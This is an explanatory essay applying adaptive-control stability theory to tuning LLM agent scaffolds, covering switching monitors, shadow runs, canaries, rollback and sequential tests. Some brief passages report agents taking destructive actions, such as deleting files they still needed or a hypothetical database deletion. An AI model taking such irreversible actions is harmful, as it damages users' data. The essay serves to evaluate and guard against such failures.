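Adjusting the controller in small steps is slow when the plant changes suddenly. In *multiple-model adaptive control*, engineers prepare several candidate models in advance and design a controller for each. A supervisor program compares the models with recent data and switches to the controller whose model fits best. That model may still mispredict how the plant will behave after the switch, so some designs allow a switch only if the new controller lies within a safe ν-gap distance of the current one.

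Switching can also cause instability when every controller is stable on its own. Ng and Kim, in *Stable adaptive control with online learning*, give an example with a state of two numbers, x1 and x2:

- Under controller A, the new x1 is 0.9·x1 and the new x2 is 10·x1 + 0.9·x2.
- Under controller B, the new x1 is 0.9·x1 + 10·x2 and the new x2 is 0.9·x2.

Starting from (1, 0), controller A alone raises x2 to about 39, and then both numbers decay. If the controllers alternate, the state goes from (1, 0) to (0.9, 10) and then to (100.81, 9). Each further pair of steps multiplies it by about 100. Each controller temporarily amplifies one number, and the switch passes the result to the other controller before it can decay.

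Ng and Kim's remedy is a monitor that computes the combined effect of the recent controllers and the proposed one, and rejects the switch if disturbances would not shrink afterward. In their simulation, it allowed a switch only about once every 140 steps, and the loop stayed stable. In a simulated Boeing 747, the monitor also stopped a bug in the learning program from making the aircraft fly without using its sensors. The monitor works with any learning program, but it needs the plant's equations, or at least a set of equations known to include the right ones.

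### Testing a candidate on recorded data

Michael Safonov and colleagues developed *unfalsified control* in the 1990s to avoid relying on a plant model. The method uses recordings of the plant's input u and output y to judge controllers that were not running at the time. For a controller that applies u = C·(r − y), it asks what command would have produced the recorded signals:

r̃ = y + u/C

It then calculates a cost from how large u and the error r̃ − y were in comparison with r̃:

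V = (‖u‖² + ‖r̃ − y‖²)/(‖r̃‖² + α)

Here ‖u‖² is u² summed over time, and α is a small positive constant. The algorithm records the highest V so far for each controller and switches to another controller if that controller's highest V is clearly lower than the current one's.

Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, show that the method can replace a good controller with a bad one. Their plant, 1/(s − 1), is unstable. A gain of 2 stabilises it, but a gain of 0.5 does not. They started with the gain of 2 and a command of sin t, and allowed a switch every five seconds. The algorithm switched to 0.5 at the first opportunity.

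The algorithm chose the bad controller because, in the steady oscillation and ignoring α, the formula gives it a cost of 2 and the good controller a cost of 5. The recorded signals come from a stable loop, so they don't show the growth that the bad controller's gain of 0.5 would cause. Once that controller was running, the growth appeared in the data and the algorithm eventually switched back. But when the plant started far from rest, the bad controller ran for 35 seconds and the control signal reached 1.2 million.

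Two other methods gather more relevant data. In one, Dehghani, Anderson and colleagues inject a test signal while the old controller keeps the plant stable, then pass the measurements through a filter built from the new controller. The phase of the result shows whether the loop would be stable with the new controller. A rough measurement is enough, and smaller controller changes need less testing, but the method assumes a linear plant.

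Rosa, Shamma and colleagues, in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, instead judge each controller by how it performs in use. If the signals have not shrunk enough by the end of a trial period, the program disqualifies the controller. In Rohrs's simulation with a constant command and a ripple at 8 radians per second, it disqualified two pairs of gains and then settled on a stable pair. A long trial keeps a bad controller running longer, but a short one may disqualify a good controller before it can settle the plant. Large swings are possible with either a long or a short trial.

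### No ruler for text

The ν-gap is useful because equations limit how much harm a change of a given size can do. Counting the edited words or lines in a scaffold gives no such limit. In the Meta-Harness paper, Lee and colleagues write that small changes to the code for retrieval, memory or prompts can affect behaviour many steps later.

In one run, two revisions of the scaffold shared a prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself, and the agent apparently deleted things it still needed. The revisions scored 58.9% and 57.8%, down from 64.4% for the starting scaffold. The editor blamed the shared prompt, and two of the bug fixes scored 63.3% with the original prompt. Another revision removed just two lines of code, which seemed to trap the agent in repeated checks, and it also scored below the starting scaffold. With 89 tasks, chance could explain part of these drops, but counting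 the words changed would not have identified the cleanup instruction as dangerous.

### Distance measured on behaviour

An editor can instead measure how much the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose 50% of the old version's tool calls read files, 30% edit them and 20% run tests, while the new version's shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. Half the sum of the absolute differences gives a change of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends detecting such shifts automatically and running a new round of stress tests when one is found.

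A large distance is a good reason to look closer, but a small one doesn't guarantee that the change is safe, because an agent can make the same mix of calls as before and still delete the wrong file. The measurement also covers only the tasks that the editor ran, just as an identified model covers only the controller that was running during identification. The editor could borrow the idea behind Guerrero and colleagues' method by finding tasks on which the two versions behave differently and writing more tasks like them.

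It helps to measure several behaviours separately. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), general-purpose additions to prompts moved valid JSON output, use of citations and instruction-following in different directions.

### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the new version receives real requests alongside the old one, but only the old version's outputs take effect. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow runs for high-risk uses such as clinical software, where engineers can use them to check accuracy without risk to patients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places them after offline tests and simulations but before any live trial.

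Shadow runs suit tasks with a single answer, such as summarising a document. On longer tasks, they have the same flaw as Safonov's test. If the new version of a customer-service agent asks a different question, the customer's recorded reply still answers the old one, and the rest of the recording shows how the conversation went under the old version. With a coding agent, the editor can avoid most of this problem by giving each version its own copy of the repository and letting it finish the task. The copies still don't show how users would have reacted to the results.

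### Staged release

A staged release, or canary, gives the new version a small share of real work. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests sending it 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and returning to the old version immediately if the results get worse. The new version's actions now have real consequences, so the data show how it behaves in its own feedback loop.

But a small canary can miss many problems. Suppose the coding agent handles 2,000 tasks a day and passes 80% of them. A 5% canary that lasts two days covers 200 tasks. If the new version passes only 75%, a comparison at the 95% level will miss the drop about 60% of the time. If the new version has a serious fault that appears once in 1,000 tasks, the canary has only an 18% chance of including at least one case. The canary still limits the harm, though it doesn't protect the customers in the 5%. It would produce 0.2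 such faults on average, compared with four in a full release over the same two days.

The best evidence that such a process works comes from the bank Nubank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank tests each new prompt offline. Only versions that match or beat the current one go on to A/B tests against it with real customers. Customer satisfaction rose in each of five deployments. For the agent that handles card deliveries, the satisfaction score rose by 37 points and the share of cases resolved without a human by 29 points. Offline scores correlated strongly with results on real customers.

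This supports using offline scores to choose between versions. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the A/B tests covered only versions that had already passed the offline check, and rare, serious failures can occur even when the correlation is good on average. Live testing also found a problem that had little to do with the prompts, in which one agent resolved slightly fewer cases without a human because some requests to the language model failed. A team could measure how many harmful edits such a process stops by mixing faulty versions in with good ones, serving them to simulated customers and counting how many faulty ones reach full release.

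### Rolling back

A team can't roll back a harmful change until it detects the problem, and Anthropic took between 4 and 34 days to reverse its three harmful changes to Claude Code. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends setting a stop condition in advance and deciding clearly who has the authority to stop the trial. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) adds that the version saved for rollback may need to include tools, permissions and approval rules as well as prompts.

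Restoring the old scaffold does not undo actions the new one took, such as sending an email or deleting a record that no one had backed up. For agents that can change records, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* suggests that shadow runs or human approval may be better than a live trial. Nubank designs its tools so that a repeated call has no further effect, which prevents an agent from issuing two cards when it retries a request.

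An agent's memory can also carry damage from one version to another, much as the state does in Ng and Kim's example. Suppose one version of the coding agent writes short notes and always rereads the code, while another writes detailed notes and relies on them. Each works well alone. If a canary alternates between them in the same repository, the second version will rely on the first one's short notes and make mistakes, so the editor should keep each repository on one version during the trial. A rollback can cause the same mismatch, so the editor should restore the notes together with the prompt.

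## Do the classical stability theorems apply to a language model?

Staged releases and rollbacks limit the damage from a bad edit, but they do not guarantee that a long series of edits will end with a good scaffold. Adaptive control has theorems that give such a guarantee, but they rest on assumptions about the plant, at least one of which is false for almost any prompt.

### A theorem from 1980

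Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines published one of the main theorems in 1980. In the version that Annaswamy and Fradkov give, the plant has no noise and obeys

y(k) = a1·y(k−1) + … + an·y(k−n) + b0·u(k−d) + … + bm·u(k−d−m)

Here y is the output, u is the input, and d is the delay before an input has any effect. The a's and b's are constants that the designer does not know. The theorem makes four assumptions:

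1. The designer knows n, m and d.
2. The plant's zeros are stable, which means that holding the output on target never requires an input that grows without limit.
3. The polynomials formed from the a's and the b's have no common factor, so no shorter equation describes the same behaviour.
4. b0 is not zero, and the designer knows its sign and a lower bound on its size.

The controller sets u to a weighted sum of recent outputs, recent inputs and the target. Once the resulting output arrives, it works out what input its current weights would have chosen to produce that output, and compares this with the input it really applied. If φ is the list of signals, θ the weights and ε the difference between the two inputs, the new weights are

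θ + γ·φ·ε/(c + φᵀφ)

where c is positive and γ lies between 0 and 2. For any bounded target and any starting point, three conclusions follow. The inputs and outputs stay bounded, the tracking error goes to zero, and the sum of the squared tracking errors is finite.

The first conclusion is trivial for the coding agent because the score always lies between 0 and 200. The second conclusion, that the failures go to zero, would be useful, but even in control theory it requires a plant without noise. With noise, the goal becomes the smallest variance that any controller could achieve.

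### Order and delay

The number n measures how far back the plant's past still matters. If the evaluation suite starts every task from a clean copy, and the editor waits for each score before the next revision, the score depends only on the current scaffold. Then n is zero and d is one revision, so the editor can make the first assumption true by design. The assumption is much harder to satisfy on customers' work, because notes that the agent wrote months ago can affect today's result, and n is unknown unless the notes expire.

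Control engineers have partly relaxed this assumption. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe "high-order tuners", which need the plant's relative degree but not n. These tuners require a more complicated controller that uses both its settings and their rates of change. Rohrs's simulations showed that an adaptive controller can become unstable when the assumed relative degree is wrong.

### The sign of a correction

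The sign of b0 determines which way the controller should change its input. An editor knows the sign for a target length, but for most other instructions has to find it by running the suite with and without the instruction. The sign may differ between tasks. In Hamm and Zhang's experiments, one edit raised the average score but lowered the score on geometry. The sign may also reverse when the language model changes.

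In 1983 Nussbaum showed that a controller can do without the sign. A standard version of the idea, applied to Polderman's plant dy/dt = a·y + b·u, is

u = k²·cos(k)·y  and  dk/dt = y²

As k grows, the cosine keeps changing sign, and the factor k² makes each swing larger than the last. Eventually the feedback has the right sign and is strong enough to drive the error to zero, and k stops growing. The table shows the downside of this method when a = 1 and the output starts at 0.1.

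| Rule | b | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| Polderman's direct rule, which needs b to be positive | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nussbaum's rule | 1 | 2.1 |
| Nussbaum's rule | −1 | 7.1 |

Annaswamy and Fradkov warn that some relaxations of this kind are not robust because they rely on high gain. Here, a constant disturbance would keep k growing into ranges where the feedback has the wrong sign and is stronger than before. An editor can instead search for the sign by trying an instruction and its opposite on the evaluation suite, where a wrong guess wastes only a test run.

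### Stable zeros

Suppose that every hour the coding agent saves by skipping documentation adds two hours of work the following week. The editor wants each week's work to take one hour less than normal. The agent has to save 1 hour in the first week, then 3, 7, 15 and 31 in the weeks after. The total is on target every week, while the skipped documentation grows without limit. This plant has an unstable zero. The theorem excludes such plants because a controller that tracked the target perfectly would cause the same unlimited growth.

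Nobody can calculate the zeros of a scaffold, but the editor can look for the symptom of unstable ones, a steady score with rising effort, by recording prompt length, tool calls and skipped steps alongside the score. This pattern is a warning, not proof. Successive releases of Qwen Code used more tokens for the same results, but that may be only because they had accumulated features. Control engineers have extended adaptive methods to some plants with unstable zeros, but Annaswamy and Fradkov list drawbacks that include a need for persistent excitation and much more computation.

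### Linear dependence on the settings

The controller in the theorem is a weighted sum, so the weights enter it linearly. This makes the proof possible. As Gaudio and colleagues explain, designers start from an equation that links the measured error to the error in the settings. In the linear case, ε equals φᵀ times the error in the weights, and each update changes the squared distance between the weights and their true values by

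−γ·ε²/(c + φᵀφ) · (2 − γ·φᵀφ/(c + φᵀφ))

This is never positive when γ is between 0 and 2, so an update can never move the weights further from the truth.

When the output depends nonlinearly on the settings, the same approach can stop short of the target. Suppose the output is θ³ − 3θ and the target is 18, which requires θ = 3. If θ starts at −2, small steps that reduce the squared error raise it to −1. The output there is 2 and the slope is zero, so θ stays at −1 with an error of 16. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe proofs for outputs that are convex or concave in the settings, but the methods involved go beyond gradient descent. For neural networks with several layers, many designs adjust only the outer layer, whose weights affect the output linearly. Very few proofs allow the hidden layers to change too.

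A system prompt has no coordinates in which its effect could be linear, but linearity also implies that the effects of separate edits add up, and this can be tested. If one edit raises the score by five tasks and another raises it by three, the two together should raise it by eight. The effects of the instruction to run all the tests and the limit of 40 tool calls would not add up on long jobs. But the test needs four runs of the suite: with neither edit, with each alone, and with both. With a standard deviation of 6.5 tasks per run, the estimated interaction has a standard deviation of 13, so it would have to reach about 25 tasks to stand out from noise.

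### Bounded signals can still be enormous

The theorem gives no numerical limit on how large the signals may become. In one example, the plant is y(k+1) = a·y(k) + u(k) and the target is zero. The controller applies u = −â·y, starts from â = 0, and uses the theorem's update with γ = c = 1.

| True a | Output at successive steps |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01, 0.1, 1.0, 9.9, 49, 2.5, 0.00005 |
| 100 | 0.01, 1.0, 100, 5,000, 25, almost 0 |

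Both runs satisfy all three conclusions, although in the second the output grows to 500,000 times its starting value. It grows this much because the controller learns nothing useful about *a* until the output is already large.

A score doesn't show this kind of damage. If the coding agent deletes a customer's database during one job and then performs perfectly forever, its failure rate still goes to zero.

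### A controller trained for a different plant

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a second gap for neural networks used as controllers. Suppose engineers train a network on one version of a plant until it controls that plant well. No proof shows that the weights converge even during this training. The plant then changes unexpectedly, while new disturbances or unmodeled dynamics appear. They consider such a loop highly prone to bursting, because the network may never have been trained for the new conditions. In 2021 they called it an open problem to guarantee that signals stay bounded, errors converge and performance is optimal.

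A language model used in a customer's repository is in much the same position. Its provider finished training it before it was used there, and the repository, the tools and the users' requests all change afterwards. The model's weights usually stay fixed in use, which removes one source of drift, but the prompt and the agent's notes keep changing.

### Guarantees for agents in 2026

Several papers from 2026 offer control-theoretic guarantees for agents built on language models. Their proofs either cover the machinery around the model or assume a limit on its errors.

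*Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026) proves the most. Its agent configures a company's defences against hackers. The agent uses deterministic tools to calculate, for example, the best response to an attacker, and code restricts its choices to a finite catalog. The proof checker Lean verified a Lyapunov function for this system. The result includes *input-to-state stability*, which means that the system's distance from its resting point is at most the sum of two terms. The first fades with time, and the second depends on the size of the disturbance, which here is the attacker.

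The certificate covers every controller that chooses from the catalog, so it holds even if the language model chooses badly, and a provider can replace the model without affecting the proof. In tests, Claude Sonnet 4 cut the attacker's expected payoff by 59% compared with a simple fixed rule. Claude Haiku 4.5 settled on worse choices but never left the catalog. However, the guarantee covers only what the equations and the catalog describe, and a coding agent that may run any shell command has no such catalog.

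*A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory* (Nogueira and Skogestad, 2026) also puts the safety property outside the language model. In its design, each feedback loop in a process has its own language-model agent. When the agents' demands conflict, a fixed chain of rules picks the smallest or largest demand. If one agent outputs a fan speed of 40% to control temperature and another outputs 60% to control humidity, a rule that picks the largest demand sets the fan to 60%, regardless of the agents' reasoning.

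This settles every conflict predictably but does not correct bad demands. If both agents request 0% on a hot day, the result is 0%. Nogueira and Skogestad also tried a version in which Claude resolves the conflicts, but its outcomes are not guaranteed to be deterministic. Their evidence comes from a single case, the ventilation of a dairy barn over four days. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) adds a check that tries each proposal on a simulated copy of the plant, and reports cases in which this check fails.

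*Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey by Du and Chan (2026), looks for a general stability condition for physical systems in which a language model acts as a slow supervisor over a fast conventional controller. It treats the model's reply as an ideal value plus an error δ, and assumes a known limit on how often δ exceeds any given size. If the fast loop is input-to-state stable and a small error in the reply causes only a small error in that loop's input, the whole system should stay within a range that depends on δ. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", and name the lack of stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

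The template works better for replies that set a target than for replies that set a gain. Take the plant dy/dt = y + u with the controller u = −2y + r, which brings y to the target r. If the language model sets r too high by 1.5, the output ends up 1.5 too high. But Du and Chan also let the language model choose gains. Picking a gain of 0.5 instead of 2 is also an error of 1.5, but with r = 0 the equation becomes dy/dt = 0.5y and the output grows without limit. The error in the input is now 1.5y, which grows with the output, so a limit on δ no longer limits the disturbance.

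The probability limit is also weak over long periods. If each reply independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the tolerated error, the chance that at least one of 1,000 replies exceeds it is 63%. More fundamentally, the template needs a proven fast controller underneath the language model, and a coding agent has none because the language model chooses each action.

Majumdar (2026), in *Sparsity Is Necessary*, studies how much data a program needs to learn which tools an agent should use. Suppose there are M tools and only k of them matter. With T steps of data and a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful tools to zero, the learned rule falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to

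k·√(log M / T)

With the restriction to a few tools, going from 100 tools to 10,000 only doubles the data needed for the same accuracy. Without it, the data needed in the worst case grows 100-fold. Majumdar uses the second result to explain why agents steered only by prompts are unstable. But the proof is about a statistical estimator that starts with no knowledge of the tools, whereas a language model can read their descriptions.

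"Stability" in this paper means that the chosen set of tools settles down, which is different from the stability of a feedback loop. The guarantee also assumes that a small change in the rule causes only a small change in the results, which for a scaffold is close to assuming what needs to be proved. The printed proof that the method finds exactly the right tools also has a gap. It requires one quantity to stay below the penalty λ but bounds it only by (2 − 3α/4)·λ. Since α is at most 1, that bound is at least 1.25·λ. A larger penalty should close the gap.

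The language model enters Majumdar's theory only as ε_b, the largest error in its picture of the situation. The loss from this error is at most

(L_r/(1 − γ) + γ·R_max·L_P/(1 − γ)²)·ε_b

Here γ is the weight on each later reward relative to the one before it, R_max is the largest reward, and L_r and L_P measure how strongly an error affects rewards and later beliefs. With γ = 0.95 and the other constants equal to 1, the factor is 400. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their weighted total cannot exceed 20, so the bound is uninformative once ε_b reaches 0.05. Using the theorem would require a measured limit on ε_b that holds in every situation the agent might meet.

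Other work uses control methods without claiming that the stability theorems apply. *RAudit* (2026) regulates language models' reasoning with the standard industrial PID controller, and acknowledges that this is an approximation because language models do not behave like linear systems with constant laws.

### A stability claim put to the test

Paul (2026), in *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable*, tested a stability claim on a system similar to scaffold tuning. For each task, a controller outside a fixed language model chooses a prompt style, a way of using tools and retrieval, a memory policy, a planning policy, a verification policy and a step limit. Each of these six settings has three options, which makes 3⁶ = 729 configurations.

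Paul used two learning rules. A *bandit* estimates the reward from each configuration, usually picks the one with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. *REINFORCE* raises the probability of choosing a configuration when its reward is higher than usual.

Paul defines a controller as stable if its average reward over a window of episodes never falls by more than a chosen amount from one window to the next. Paul notes that this is much weaker than Lyapunov stability, and even an agent that failed every task would qualify. In an informal proposition, Paul claims that the bandit's expected reward will not fall after the bandit has tried every configuration at least once, and makes a similar claim for REINFORCE with a small or shrinking learning rate.

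The experiment ran Qwen2.5 7B on tool-use tasks. Each rule had two runs of 60 episodes, or 240 episodes in total. The proposition predicted no downward trends, but three of the four trends were slightly negative:

| Rule | Change in reward per episode | Change over 60 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, first run | −0.0045 | −0.27 |
| Bandit, second run | +0.0005 | +0.03 |
| REINFORCE, first run | −0.0024 | −0.14 |
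| REINFORCE, second run | −0.0008 | −0.05 |

These results do not refute the proposition. With 60 episodes, a run can try at most 8% of the configurations, so no run met the condition of trying them all. Paul gives the same explanation and adds that in a companion study, even 300 episodes were too few for these controllers to catch up with a fixed scaffold tuned in advance. The trends could also be due to chance. If each trend were equally likely to point up or down, at least three of the four would be negative 31% of the time. If a success adds 1 to the reward and the success rate is about 60%, random variation in success alone gives each slope a standard error of about 0.0037.

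The proposition is itself flawed, because one try of each configuration is not enough. Suppose configuration A always earns 0.55, while B earns 1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise 0. Ignoring random trials, the bandit picks B 60% of the time after trying each once. If B then fails, its observed average drops to 0.5 and the bandit switches to A, although B's true average is higher. The chance of picking B therefore falls from 60% to 36% on the following try, and the expected reward falls from 0.580 to 0.568. With enough tries of both, the estimates would become accurate and the reward would recover.

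Paul also checked whether the controller's confidence, measured as the probability it assigned to the configuration it chose, could show when to call in a person. This probability averaged 0.0014, or about 1/729, while the agent succeeded in 64% of episodes with the bandit and 58% with REINFORCE. The measure was useless for this purpose because it reflects how many configurations are available, and many of them may work equally well.

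Meeting the proposition's condition would take at least 729 episodes per run. Estimating every configuration's success rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 67,000 episodes. If the controller chose only two of the six settings, there would be nine configurations, and the same accuracy would take about 830 episodes.

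## What can be guaranteed without equations for the language model?

Some theorems apply to any language model because they treat it as a black box that takes a scaffold and a task and returns a pass or a fail. Their conditions concern the tasks, the editor's access to the scores, or the amount of change over time, and an editor can arrange or at least estimate some of these. The guarantees are narrower than those of the 1980 theorem, and many need far more than 200 tasks.

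### Reusing the same tasks

Suppose an editor tests 50 edits that have no effect, so every version passes 80% of the 200 tasks on average. The score from one run has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and the best of 50 independent runs is typically about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. The winning edit therefore scores about 86%, 6 points above its true pass rate.

The error can be much larger when each step builds on earlier scores. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into one classifier.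 It scored over 63% on the holdout set. The best of 10,000 random classifiers would score only about 52% on a set of that size. An editor takes a similar risk by testing instructions one at a time and merging all those that seemed to help.

Their remedy, Thresholdout, lets the analyst study the training set freely but puts a program between the analyst and the holdout set. For each question, the program follows these steps:

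1. It compares the results on the two sets.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it reports the training result.
3. Otherwise it reports the holdout result with noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 0.04, this prevented the overfitting in the experiment. When 20 of the attributes were informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

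The theorem behind the method requires holdout examples drawn independently from the population of interest. The number of questions can then grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them overfit. But the constants in the formula make it impractical. It requires about 25 million tasks to evaluate 50 edits to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of five overfitting edits. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the proof's values for direct use.

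*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives a simpler rule for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of 0.05, a competitor can improve only about 20 times, and so learns little about the test set. After k submissions on n examples, the worst-case error is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with √k. No method can do better than order √(log k/n). With 50 submissions and 200 tasks, the Ladder's guaranteed error bound is wider than ±50 points, which is too wide to be useful, but hiding small differences from the editor is still sensible.

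Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply the same idea to agents that revise themselves. The program that writes the edits learns only whether each one passed. That leaves a countable number of possible histories, and the method divides a 5% risk of error among all of them. If the editor tests one edit per round, the share for round t after p acceptances is

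0.05 / [t(t+1) · (p+1)(p+2) · C(t−1, p)]

where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier rounds. Half of each share goes to the acceptance test and half to a lower bound on the total gain. With 95% probability, every edit accepted during the whole run is then a real improvement.

On the coding agent's suite, the first edit would need eight wins and no losses to be accepted. The fiftieth edit, after five acceptances, would need 43 wins and no losses, but an agent that passes 80% of 200 tasks has only 40 failures left to fix. Tuning under the guarantee would therefore stop unless the company added tasks. *Certified Long-Horizon Code Agent Evolution via Validation-Gated Skill Optimization* (2026) gives formulas for the number of tasks such a run needs.

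Sun and colleagues tested their rule on a program that classifies forest types, with 2,000 evaluation examples and 30 runs of 200 rounds. Keeping the best-scoring change in each round led to about 390 accepted changes, 75 of which brought no real gain. Their rule accepted about 96, all real improvements. But the final gains were almost the same, at 7.04 and 7.02 points, so the false acceptances did little lasting harm.

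Reused benchmarks also often hold up better than the worst case suggests. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) cites studies in which most gains on old benchmarks carried over to new test sets. It explains this by arguing that a result with a short description cannot contain much information about the test set. The same research agents did overfit when they had access to the validation data. By this reasoning, a short general prompt is less likely to overfit than one with a separate line for every failed task.

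These methods, like a dead zone, keep an editor from adapting to noise, and Sun and colleagues' version does so over a series of edits. The methods do not stop parameter drift, because they cannot distinguish between prompts with the same score. They also rely on future work resembling the tasks in the suite.

### Following a moving target

The right prompt may change when the language model does. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, study a chooser with K options whose average rewards move over time. They limit the total movement V, which is the sum over all steps of the largest change in any option's average. *Regret* is the shortfall compared with someone who always knows which option is currently best. Over T steps, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of order

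(K·V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

The proof that no method can do better uses a hypothetical world where, at regular intervals, a randomly chosen option becomes the best. Its advantage is so small that no method can reliably identify the best option before the next change.

Their method comes within a small factor of this limit. It runs a standard bandit algorithm and discards its past results every (K·ln K)^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3) steps. If a company chooses among five prompts over 10,000 tasks, the method restarts about every 1,480 tasks when V is 0.5 and about every 370 when V is 4. The limit on regret is twice as high in the second case. Keeping more old results reduces noise, but more of them are out of date.

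If V grows in proportion to T, no method can make the average loss per task shrink to zero. In simulations with two options, regret grew roughly as T^0.70 when V was fixed, close to the predicted T^0.67. It grew roughly as T when V grew as T^0.9.

Periodic resets, a sliding window and gradual discounting are all ways to forget old results, and *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) shows that each achieves the best possible order of regret. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that even with precise measurements, a chooser has to monitor options that may have improved while nobody was trying them. For example, an instruction that the editor rejected in March may help after the model changes in April.

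These results address the outdated estimates that follow a jump, but they cover only a fixed list of options, whereas an editor keeps writing new prompts. V is also hard to know in advance. The results concern only average reward, which hides rare, serious failures.

### Checking as often as necessary

An ordinary significance test assumes that the editor fixed the number of tasks in advance. If the editor instead checks a 5% test after every batch and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm is about 19% after ten equal batches and 32% after fifty. A *confidence sequence* avoids this problem. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a series of ranges that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value, so the editor can stop at any time.

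The betting method that ZayxShawn used to accept edits can also detect a drop in the agent's pass rate. Suppose the agent normally passes 74.5% of tasks, and the editor wants to detect a fall to 60% quickly. The stake starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 0.40/0.255, or 1.57, and each pass by 0.60/0.745, or 0.81. If the tasks are independent and the pass rate is still at least 74.5%, the stake has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. If the rate has fallen to 60%, the stake reaches 1,000 after about 140 tasks on average.

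The stake shrinks while the agent is doing well. After 1,000 good tasks, it would be so small that the alarm would go off only about 1,000 tasks after a decline began. The editor can avoid this delay by resetting the stake to 1 every week, and the chance of a false alarm is then at most about 5% per year.

If a language model grades the answers, a change in the grader can look like a change in the agent. *Who Drifted* (2026) separates the two by having the grader keep scoring a set of answers that people have already labelled. This assumes that the human labels remain a valid standard.

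In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use sequential tests to decide on a whole batch of edits. The result is a specific edit that meets the requirement, "none better", or "undecided" if the testing budget runs out. In their main experiment, a small language model rewrote its own system prompt, with eight candidates in each of 48 rounds. An edit had to gain at least 2 points on 1,500 mathematics problems and lose no more than 2 on 1,500 general questions.

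The method needed 19.4% of the possible test runs on average and gave no wrong verdict in 384 replays. In 41 of the 48 rounds, the correct verdict was "none better". A common shortcut accepts the first edit that does better on three mathematics problems and no worse on a few general questions. In 58% of replays, this shortcut accepted an edit that failed the requirement.

Wang and colleagues then ran a separate loop with each rule, three times each, with the same testing budget. The shortcut accepted 22 edits, 18 of which failed the requirement, and accuracy on new mathematics problems ended 0.8 points below the start. The sequential method accepted three edits and gained 11.2 points. A two-stage method that first used the shortcut and then tested the accepted edits on every task gained 7.5 points, and the difference between 11.2 and 7.5 was within the noise.

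Sequential testing prevents an editor from reacting to a lucky early lead, and it detects a jump sooner than a long average does. But Wang and colleagues' guarantee covers only the tasks in the table, so edits can still overfit to those tasks over many rounds. The guarantee also depends on reading the tasks in random order. In another of their experiments, 20.8% of verdicts were wrong when the order was fixed.

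### When the language model learns from the scaffold

So far we have assumed that the language model changes independently of the scaffold. But a provider may train the next version on traces that customers' scaffolds produced, and customers then adjust their scaffolds to that version. The closest theory is *performative prediction*, which deals with predictions that affect their own outcomes (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, *Performative Prediction*, 2020). For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

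Let D(θ) be the data that appear while a predictor with parameters θ is in use. Each round of retraining picks the parameters that fit the latest data best:

θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θ(t))

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the condition under which this settles:

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in θ, γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how strongly the loss's gradient responds to changes in the data and parameters. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the resting point by at most εβ/γ, much as a + bf multiplied the error in the cruise control example. If the data shift too much in response to θ, or the loss curves too little, retraining may never settle.

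An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that retraining can settle on a predictor that doesn't have the lowest error. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 + 0.2θ for one group of people and 0.3 − 0.2θ for another, while the predictor gives 0.5 + θ and 0.5 − θ. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives θ = 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, and settles at 0.25. At that value the predictions match the actual probabilities, and the mean squared error is 0.188. At θ = 0.333 the predictions are too extreme, but the error is only 0.183 because they push people toward more predictable behaviour.

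A simple case shows how a scaffold and a language model could chase each other. A company wants its agent to run the project's tests four times per task. The language model runs them once by itself, so the prompt asks for three more runs. The next version learns from these traces and runs the tests four times unprompted, but the old prompt still asks for three more, which makes seven. If every version copies the latest traces and every prompt is one version out of date, the number of runs goes

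4, 7, 7, 4, 1, 1, 4, 7, …

and never settles. This is the cycle that full corrections produce with a delay of one revision. Now suppose that half of the training data never changes and always shows one test run. The sequence becomes 4, 5.5, 4.75, 3.6, 3.4, 3.9, 4.2 and settles at 4.

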